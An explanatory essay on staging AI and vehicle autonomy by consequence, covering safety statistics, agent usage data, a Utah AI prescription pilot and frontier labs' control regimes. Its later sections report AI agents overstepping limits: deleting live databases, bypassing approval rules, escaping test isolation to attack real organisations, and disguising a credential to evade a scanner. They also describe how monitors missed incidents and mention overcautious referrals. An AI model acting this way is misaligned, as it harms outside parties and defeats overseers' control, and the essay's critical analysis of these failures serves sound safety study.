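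Much of this confidence comes from θ. To be 95% sure about a future 100 times as long as the past, the engineers have to be almost 95% sure before they start. They might base θ on similar products that turned out to be free of faults, or on the share of faults that their checks usually catch, but both can mislead. Bishop and colleagues recall that the software on the first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it, despite expensive checks.

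Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how much a small doubt about safety can raise the estimated risk. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models crash no more than once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% crash once in 100. With no other information, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000. A backup argument that even a bad model would crash no more than once in 10,000 flights would cut that to about one in 100,000. Crash-free flights also lower the estimated risk, but they rule out the most dangerous models sooner than less dangerous ones. A model that crashes once in 100 flights would almost never complete 1,000 flights without a crash, while one that crashes once in 1,000 would do so 37% of the time.

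### Mine trucks, metros and consumer cars

Bishop and colleagues contrast two extremes. One extreme is small fleets that do a limited, well-understood task in a protected place, such as trucks in an open mine or driverless metro trains. The other is cars that a maker sells to millions of people to drive anywhere.

Their method suits the small fleets. In a protected place, the safety system that stops the machine may be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, so a high θ is plausible. The operator also avoids changing the machine or how it works, so past trips resemble future ones. With a horizon of five times past operation, five clean years would cover the remaining 25 years of a fleet's 30-year life.

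Consumer cars meet dangers that no simple safety system can handle, and their makers update the software often. They also drive so far that some deaths are inevitable. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has an even chance of killing someone within about 64 million miles. A death in the first 100,000 kilometres would be a serious warning, but one after 64 million miles would not. The method treats both deaths the same way, because any mishap proves the system has a fault and reduces confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for consumer cars only in the early period.

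Mines fit the description less well than metros do. The 53 driverless-truck incidents in Western Australia included collisions but no deaths, so the trucks there avoided mishaps only if "mishap" means a death. The trucks' digital map also keeps changing, whereas a metro's track stays fixed.

### When evidence counts somewhere else

The industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict, because small changes seldom ruin a reliable system. They argue that the old record should still count if engineers have good reason to think the system will be no worse in its new setting.

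A harder test setting can provide such a reason. Suppose a vehicle fails once in 10,000 trips in rain and once in a million in the dry. If half its test trips are in rain, it fails about once in 20,000 trips. In a town where one trip in 10 is in rain, it would fail about once in 90,000. The record from the wetter place can therefore support operation in the drier one, but not the other way round. Aurora's trucks stop in bad weather, so their miles are weak evidence of how safely they would drive in storms.

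If the only change to a system is an added independent safety monitor, the old record can also serve as evidence for the new system, which should fail only where the old one would have. Fixing known faults is a slightly weaker reason to rely on the old record, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults.

A small doubt about the new setting can add millions of miles of testing. Zhao and colleagues consider moving the car that needed 69 million death-free miles in one city to a second city. If the engineers are certain that the second city is no more dangerous, they need no further testing. If they are 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more death-free miles there, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the engineers' strong prior confidence applied only to the first city.

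More driving in the first city can't always remove this doubt. In one of Salako and colleagues' examples, the engineers are 95% sure that the second setting is no worse than the first. Their confidence in the car's safety there peaks at about 500 million clean miles in the first setting, then declines. A clean record that long suggests that the car is almost perfect in the first setting, but the car could still fail in the second.

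Software updates raise the same problem, because the new version may be worse than the one with the safety record. If no evidence carried over, a company that updates its cars every month would have to start collecting it again each month. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, study how to carry evidence across such changes.

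On this reasoning, Kodiak's 58,000 hours on slow oilfield roads are good evidence that its trucks can keep running with nobody aboard, but poor evidence about stopping on an interstate. Waymo's experience suggests the problem is real, since it suspended its freeway service within months despite five years of driverless rides in cities.

### What the record leaves out

These calculations also assume accurate records of mishaps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that decides whether to allow a driverless car's planned move. The monitor can fail by intervening in a safe move or allowing a dangerous one. The paper compares a record that gives the type of each failure with one that only counts failures.

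The missing detail, the type of failure, makes no difference while the record is clean, but it can matter a great deal after a single failure. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that it failed would ask for about 10 billion more correct decisions to restore confidence, while one who knows the type of failure would ask for about 10 trillion. A sound monitor might make nearly all its rare mistakes in one way, so a mistake of the other type is stronger evidence that the monitor is unsound. Under weaker starting assumptions, no number of correct decisions would be enough.

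Salako and Muhammad also tested the usual assumption that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. If failures cluster, a long clean run may only mean that conditions have been easy, and in a worst-case calculation, confidence eventually falls as the run gets longer. Incidents with driverless mine trucks fit this pattern, since 10 of the 53 were slides on wet roads.

Unreported failures are a serious problem for staging by visibility, because fewer people can report failures where few people look. A missing report, like the near miss that a mine driver never mentioned, makes the record look cleaner and the horizon look longer, so the company may expand when it should stop.

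### The dilemma

The safest places to gain experience also provide the least evidence about rare, severe failures. The hypothetical vehicle described earlier makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. It endangers someone 100 times less often on a fenced site than on a city street because fewer people are within reach. Its chance of running for 100,000 hours without endangering anyone is 95% on the site and less than 1% on the street. An hour without harm on the site therefore provides only a hundredth as much evidence about the software as an hour without harm on the street.

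Counting errors instead of injuries is part of the answer. The same vehicle would make about 10 dangerous errors in its 100,000 hours on the fenced site, and an operator who logged them would learn nearly as much as on the street. But this works only for errors that conditions on the site can cause. A mine has no children running out between parked cars, so the operator can't learn there how the software would respond to them.

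Staging by consequence therefore protects people early on but doesn't show whether the later stages are safe. A company can fill some of the gap in evidence with simulation and staged tests, but it has to show that these resemble real operation. Eventually someone has to decide whether to expose the public to a machine whose worst failures nobody has been able to measure.

### Positive trust balance

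In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Wagner accept that this uncertainty will remain. They describe a circular problem in which only deployment can resolve the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is too great to justify deployment. Many people in the industry want a "positive risk balance", meaning that driverless cars do less harm than human drivers, but Koopman and Wagner doubt that a company can prove this before deployment.

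A hypothetical example illustrates the gap between testing and deployment. A company simulates 10 billion miles of driving, bases the simulation on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and checks it with 10 million miles of road tests. Suppose there are 50 kinds of dangerous event, each of which happens once in 100 million miles. About 18 of them would be missing from the recorded driving. A large fleet would meet one of those 18 about every 5.5 million miles, and nobody would have tested the cars on it.

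Their alternative, positive trust balance, has four parts. The company tests as thoroughly as practical before launch, and follows established engineering standards. After launch it watches for near misses as well as crashes and corrects their causes. It also needs a strong safety culture, so that managers don't launch a poor product on the promise of fixing it later. The company must have good evidence that the car will be acceptably safe, but it needn't be certain.

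This is a more realistic standard than 275 million death-free miles, and it makes use of the period when evidence accumulates fastest. But near misses are useful only if they have a known relationship to serious crashes, and Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on a falling number of test-driver takeovers. The approach also depends on the company's honesty and discipline, which are hard for outsiders to check, as the Uber and Cruise crashes showed.

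Koopman and Wagner support starting with small pilots, but they don't say how large the first ones should be or how fast they should grow. A company could use the confidence horizon to get a figure for the early months, provided that it records every mishap and can defend its initial confidence to an outsider.

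## Which tasks were AI agents first left to do alone?

Koopman and Wagner's approach to launching driverless cars depends on learning from small mistakes before a serious one happens. This is easier with software agents, because a user can often undo what an agent did wrong. Programming was the first work that people handed to agents on a large scale, and most errors in code are easy to find and reverse. That fits staging by consequence, but programming was also the most convenient place to start, which explains the evidence at least as well.

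### A million actions

The best figures on what agents do come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file, running a command or sending a message. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences and 10 means that it could do substantial harm. Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy, based on how far the agent seemed to act on its own instead of following explicit instructions. This isn't quite a measure of what the agent was permitted to do.

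Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and other fields each accounted for no more than a few per cent. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions or a rule that a person must approve some actions. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

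Those percentages are reassuring, but in a sample this large they still amount to about 8,000 irreversible actions and 270,000 with no sign of a person. The 270,000 is probably an undercount, because when Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved but sometimes reported a person who wasn't there.

Anthropic also grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups that scored high on one scale or the other:

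| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that a computer system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Agents had less autonomy in the riskier groups here, as staging by consequence would predict. But these are extreme cases, and the group with the highest risk score, 6.0, also scored 8.0 for autonomy. Its agents were writing hidden code to steal access keys, probably as part of security tests. Some of Claude's scores are also debatable. Its risk score of 2.2 for cryptocurrency trades seems low because a completed trade is hard to reverse, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

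The study is also limited to one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and agent use has been changing quickly. Anthropic could see each call only in isolation, so it couldn't follow an agent through a whole job or know whether somebody reviewed the result later. Counting calls also inflates programming's share, because 50 edits to the same file count as 50 calls, while booking a restaurant table may take only one or two.

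### Why code came first

Programmers already had good ways to catch and reverse each other's mistakes. Version control records every change to the code, so a team can return to any earlier version. An agent can work on a separate copy, where automated tests check its changes within minutes. A programmer then reads the changed lines before adding them to the main version. If a fault still gets through, the team can restore the previous release.

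These habits reduce the harm an error can do and let people quickly judge how well an agent works. A failed test records an error that hurt nobody, which is the kind of evidence a mine operator struggles to collect about rare dangers. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, so trust could grow more slowly there.

The first users of AI agents were also their developers, who mostly tested them on their own kind of work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) mapped the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks onto American occupations. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The researchers attributed this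 largely to developers' preference for tasks that are easy to specify and mark. The evidence is indirect, because the study covers what developers tested agents on rather than what users let them do alone.

Consequence and convenience are hard to separate in programming, because tests both limit the harm from errors and make the work easy to check. Outside programming, drafting an internal sales report is about as easy to undo as editing a file, yet business intelligence made up only a few per cent of Anthropic's sample. If low consequence had been enough, office work like this should have been common early on. Counting calls inflates programming's share, but even so, the gap suggests that convenience mattered more.

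Programming also fits the visibility claim, since the public seldom sees an agent working on a company's private code. But there is little sign that anybody chose programming for that reason. A programmer's ability to read every changed line probably matters more than low public visibility.

### Less supervision on harder tasks

Anthropic found that a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. If people staged autonomy by consequence, they would presumably do the reverse and watch agents more closely as the work became more demanding.

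Anthropic suggests two reasons. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who trust agents more. Complex tasks also aren't necessarily the ones where failure does the most harm. A compiler that fails its tests harms nobody, while a one-line change to a live payment system could do a lot of damage. The figures are therefore good evidence that people don't supervise in proportion to difficulty, but weaker evidence that they ignore potential harm.

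Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often. Measured by turns, which last from when the agent starts working until it stops, they interrupted about 9%, compared with 5% for newer users.

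Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though experienced users may instead be setting harder tasks that need more correction. Many of these sessions wouldn't meet the test for autonomy, because a user who has switched off approvals but is still watching is like the observer in the cab of an Aurora truck.

The longest turns come closer to meeting it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were giving the agent more freedom to use skills it already had. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its evidence includes its own staff's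 sessions, in which interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

### How failures change as autonomy rises

People supervising an agent can stop a mistake only if they have time to step in. A programming agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task and used an access token, a kind of digital key, that the company had obtained for managing web addresses but that could also be used to delete live data.

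That case is one of 695 public incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, and includes only cases in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it. It defines agents broadly enough to include chatbots. It rates autonomy as low in 453 cases, where the user took part in each action, and as high in 242, where the system worked on its own between check-ins.

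The failures were sorted into 12 types, all of which appeared at both levels, though in different proportions. An incident can belong to several types, and the percentages here are shares of the incidents at each level.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had time to stop a visible failure | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Old permissions stretched to new purposes | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
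| Nobody could repair the damage | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| An error spread before anyone noticed | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Users became unhealthily dependent | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

Part of the first contrast follows from the definitions, since an agent counts as highly autonomous only if it works between check-ins. The researchers also warn that the counts describe what journalists and others reported, not how often agents fail. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent, so newer products may explain some of the differences.

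The individual cases are more useful than the counts. At low autonomy, people usually had to correct something the AI had said, while at high autonomy they usually had to repair something it had done. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, falsely accused a German journalist of crimes he had reported on, and the accusation returned three days after its removal. Among the high-autonomy cases, Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted everything on the drive, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while testing what it could do, and couldn't restore the person's place.

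Several of the worst cases happened in programming, where mistakes are supposed to be easy to undo. Version control protects code but not live databases, and a backup is little use if the agent can delete it too. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It then deleted and rebuilt part of the system, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Whether an agent's mistake can be undone therefore depends more on what the agent has permission to change than on the kind of work.

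Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that lowering autonomy changes the form a failure takes, not whether one happens. Their data can't quite show that failures happen regardless of autonomy, because it includes only cases where something went wrong. But they are right that low autonomy doesn't guarantee minor consequences. Their low-autonomy cases include the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a Character.AI companion chatbot, which could only talk to him.

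### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has tried staging AI autonomy more deliberately. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, under a programme that temporarily waives regulations so that companies can test AI. The patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national network, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, and then approves a renewal of up to 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

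The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the stages. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy gets it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
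| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

The agreement sets one total of 250 patients for physician review, although Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. A physician had to approve every renewal in phase one, although Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the AI was prescribing with no doctor required. The pilot would therefore not meet the test for autonomy until phase two.

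The agreement limits the consequences of an error as well as the number of patients. The AI can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and it may renew only the 192 drugs on an approved list. The list leaves out warfarin, lithium and digoxin, older drugs for which a small error in dose can be dangerous. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs for safety, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But the list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding. Patients who miss doses risk a stroke, so refusing a renewal can also be dangerous.

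Results for the first five months came out in May. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The first physician agreed with about 65 of those and wanted more information on the rest. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases and agreed with the AI on all but about two. The AI passed the other 28 requests to a physician, and reviewers thought 31% of its clinical referrals were overly cautious.

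This is a good start, but the sample is small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. A renewal also counted as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it, which favors the AI. Most importantly, the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the patient forgot to mention a kidney problem and the AI didn't ask, the reviewer would probably have missed it too. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and the state has begun an independent review of the results.

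The state's own update, about three months after the launch, reported no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities, and that there was not yet robust evidence that patients benefited.

The strongest criticism came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose members learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April, 11 of the 14 members asked the state to suspend it. They argued that a clinician needs to reassess the patient for every refill, and that people who keep renewing without this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions may be an improvement on ordinary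 practice. The pilot can't settle the disagreement, because it compares the AI with a physician reading the AI's notes, not with ordinary renewals.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. In its reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), it said that a physician was still reviewing every decision and that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the five-member board overseeing the pilot consists of AI specialists, none of them doctors. The state has since formed a joint working group with the licensing board.

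The state's reason for continuing will no longer hold in phase two, when pharmacies will receive renewals before a physician has seen them. The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026. By the arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock used for cars, if 250 patients had no serious injuries, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the AI seriously injures fewer than about one patient in 80. Another 1,000 patients without a serious injury would lower that limit to about one in 400. In phase three, physicians would check at most a tenth of renewals, so they would not see most of the bad ones unless a pharmacist or patient complained. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before each step, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no scores it must reach.

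## Do AI companies set their checks by consequence or by public release?

Utah's pilot begins with its closest checks and loosens them as the AI handles more patients. The companies that build the most capable AI models have instead tended to concentrate their checks on public release. Anthropic, for example, publishes each new model with a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and test results. In the summer of 2026, several companies found that models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, including some pre-release checks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved some of their main checks earlier.

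Release is a sensible point for a check because the public starts watching then, and because a huge number of people start using the model, some of whom want help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The second reason mainly concerns misuse, but a model can also do harm through its own actions, and inside the company it may have access that no customer gets, such as to the code for its successor. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered this kind of harm, in which a model tampers with the systems of an organisation using it, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

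### How much AI already does inside the companies

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three ways to track AI development inside companies. One is the share of AI research and development that AI does itself. By that measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

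*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 items. Claude then studied how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's share on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a broad instruction and a person only supervises. No task reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Claude was in effect marking its own work, so the exact percentage deserves less weight than the steep rise. The figure also covers Claude in general, not just unreleased models.

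Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or about 370 a second, so people can't watch every step. An automatic monitor checks actions before they take effect, and it blocked about 0.002% of them, or more than 20,000 in the month. A separate system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Much of this work therefore meets the test for autonomy. The low blocking rate is only mildly reassuring, because it excludes any dangerous actions the monitor missed.

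### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into part of its research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, says that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A check made only at release would never have applied to it.

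Anthropic then reported three incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta made a similar disclosure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth case. All four happened in security exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had also run them without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

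The models attacked real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used access from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. Anthropic reran that episode from several points and the model usually carried on attacking, so its stopping may have been luck.

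In July Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were discounting strong evidence to the contrary and pursuing the task recklessly. This matters for staging because better isolation would be enough if only the network settings were at fault, but if the models also behaved badly, they could do so where isolation isn't possible. Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done or had goals beyond the exercise, and it thinks such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

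The tests had seemed nearly harmless because the models weren't supposed to be able to reach anyone outside, but that judgement about exposure was wrong. The models were deliberately attempting dangerous things, so once the connection was open, only their own restraint protected other people. Unlike a mine operator, which controls access to its own site, Anthropic relied on a barrier that a testing partner had built, and apparently didn't check that it was closed.

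The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case, which dated from January. Staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which Claude examined closely, found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In a later reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models said each time that they believed, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the 30% is hard to interpret.

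Ordinary work also caused problems, though milder ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on a server through a software flaw, and bypassing token or fee requirements for data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. According to the Korean summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail arose during tasks such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms, and in most of them Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

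### What staff use revealed at OpenAI

Staff use can also expose faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited number of staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post some research results only to Slack, the staff messaging service. The model followed conflicting public instructions, spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, and posted the results on a public website.

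The failure did little damage, but OpenAI couldn't fully reverse it. The company quickly closed the post, yet other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own record-breaking entries to a public contest. In another case, the model disguised a login credential to get it past an automatic scanner. Each step looked acceptable alone, so OpenAI's new monitor examines the whole sequence.

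OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and retrained the model. It then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad actions. After that, it restored limited access. The company sees this as evidence for deploying in small steps, and it is good evidence that a small, closely monitored group finds faults. But the model had already reached outside the company, so staff use needs a review before it starts as well as monitoring afterwards.

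In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* to assess the risks of internal use before allowing it broadly.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI set out its new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
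|---|---|---|
| **Research** | An isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| **Staff use** | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | The model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| **Public release** | Whatever customers connect it to | The same good behaviour and filters, plus later investigation of misuse |

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons for strict control during research: the model hasn't finished its safety training, researchers may run it in larger groups than customers do (including 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem), and training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody inspects individually. All three concern what the model might do rather than who is watching, so OpenAI is setting these checks by consequence. It also says the risk changes majorly when staff start using the model, although the public doesn't see this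 happen.

An incident on 20 September tested the research controls. An agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the monitor automatically halts a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet. The automatic halt probably matters more, because most of the September delay came after a person had begun investigating.

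These controls are expensive. eWeek puts the extra computing cost of monitoring at about 20% during development. In August, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" rating for cyberattack ability. OpenAI confirmed that rating in September in *Path to Astra*. A Critical model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

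Before 2026, OpenAI's policy already tied safeguards to potential harm. It required them during development for models rated "Critical", but only before release for models rated "High", the level below. Astra was the first model rated Critical, so the model that entered Hugging Face in July had been below that threshold. The rule missed it because it considered only the model's ability, while the harm also depended on how well the test environment contained the model.

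OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, an OpenAI paper, calls a full safety case an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. A company review can therefore happen early and still rest on weak evidence. An early review can also have no force if leaders can overrule it, which is why the Future of Life Institute wanted OpenAI's leaders to lose that power over the internal Safety Advisory Group.

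### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has taken a different approach by restricting one use of a new model. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, under a trial that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November, according to Gangwar (2026), *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, worries about recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor. He thinks AI may soon be able to do this without human intervention and that letting it do so would be dangerous. He wants American law to impose a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, and to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally.

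The wait is the industry's clearest case of staging by consequence, because it applies specifically to the use with perhaps the largest possible consequences and does not depend on release. Its length is harder to justify. With 90% prior confidence and a 5% limit on risk, the confidence horizon after 14 clean days is about six more weeks. But a clean record is only as reliable as the company's ability to spot mishaps, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January break-in. Its newer monitors are much faster and would have stopped all the incidents it tested. However, a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

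Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that it was mainly meant to improve the model's behaviour and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) calls six weeks substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei could extend the delay in January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic has also kept a check at release, pausing the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

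### What the critics say

The AI Futures Project's forecasters welcome the wait but think it is too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These medians come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but the ranking is plausible because a wait repeated for each model has more effect than a single pause.

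The forecasters disagree with Amodei about what should trigger a halt. He favours blocking a model whose abilities become dangerous without matching improvements in safety. They prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, because they expect constant disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough. A cap is easier to enforce, but it restricts harmless and dangerous research alike, so it is less precise than staging by consequence. They also want a pause while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

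Amodei hopes that the example set by Anthropic's measures will pull competitors towards better practice. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also pulls them towards superintelligence, and that the company's best practice is still far from adequate. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, so the disagreement is mainly about later ones.

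Few outsiders can see what an unreleased model does, and they know about the four Anthropic incidents because the company looked for them and published them. Anthropic and OpenAI are now giving some outsiders access. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff may share confidential information. OpenAI began work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These arrangements are voluntary, so either company could end them if they became inconvenient.

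### What EU law covers before release

The European Union's AI Act ties most of its duties to placing a model on the market. It exempts earlier research, testing and development, except for testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. Anthropic's exercises took place on the real internet only by accident, so a company could argue that the exemption still covers them. A test that accidentally reaches the real internet might then face lighter rules than one openly planned to run in the real world.

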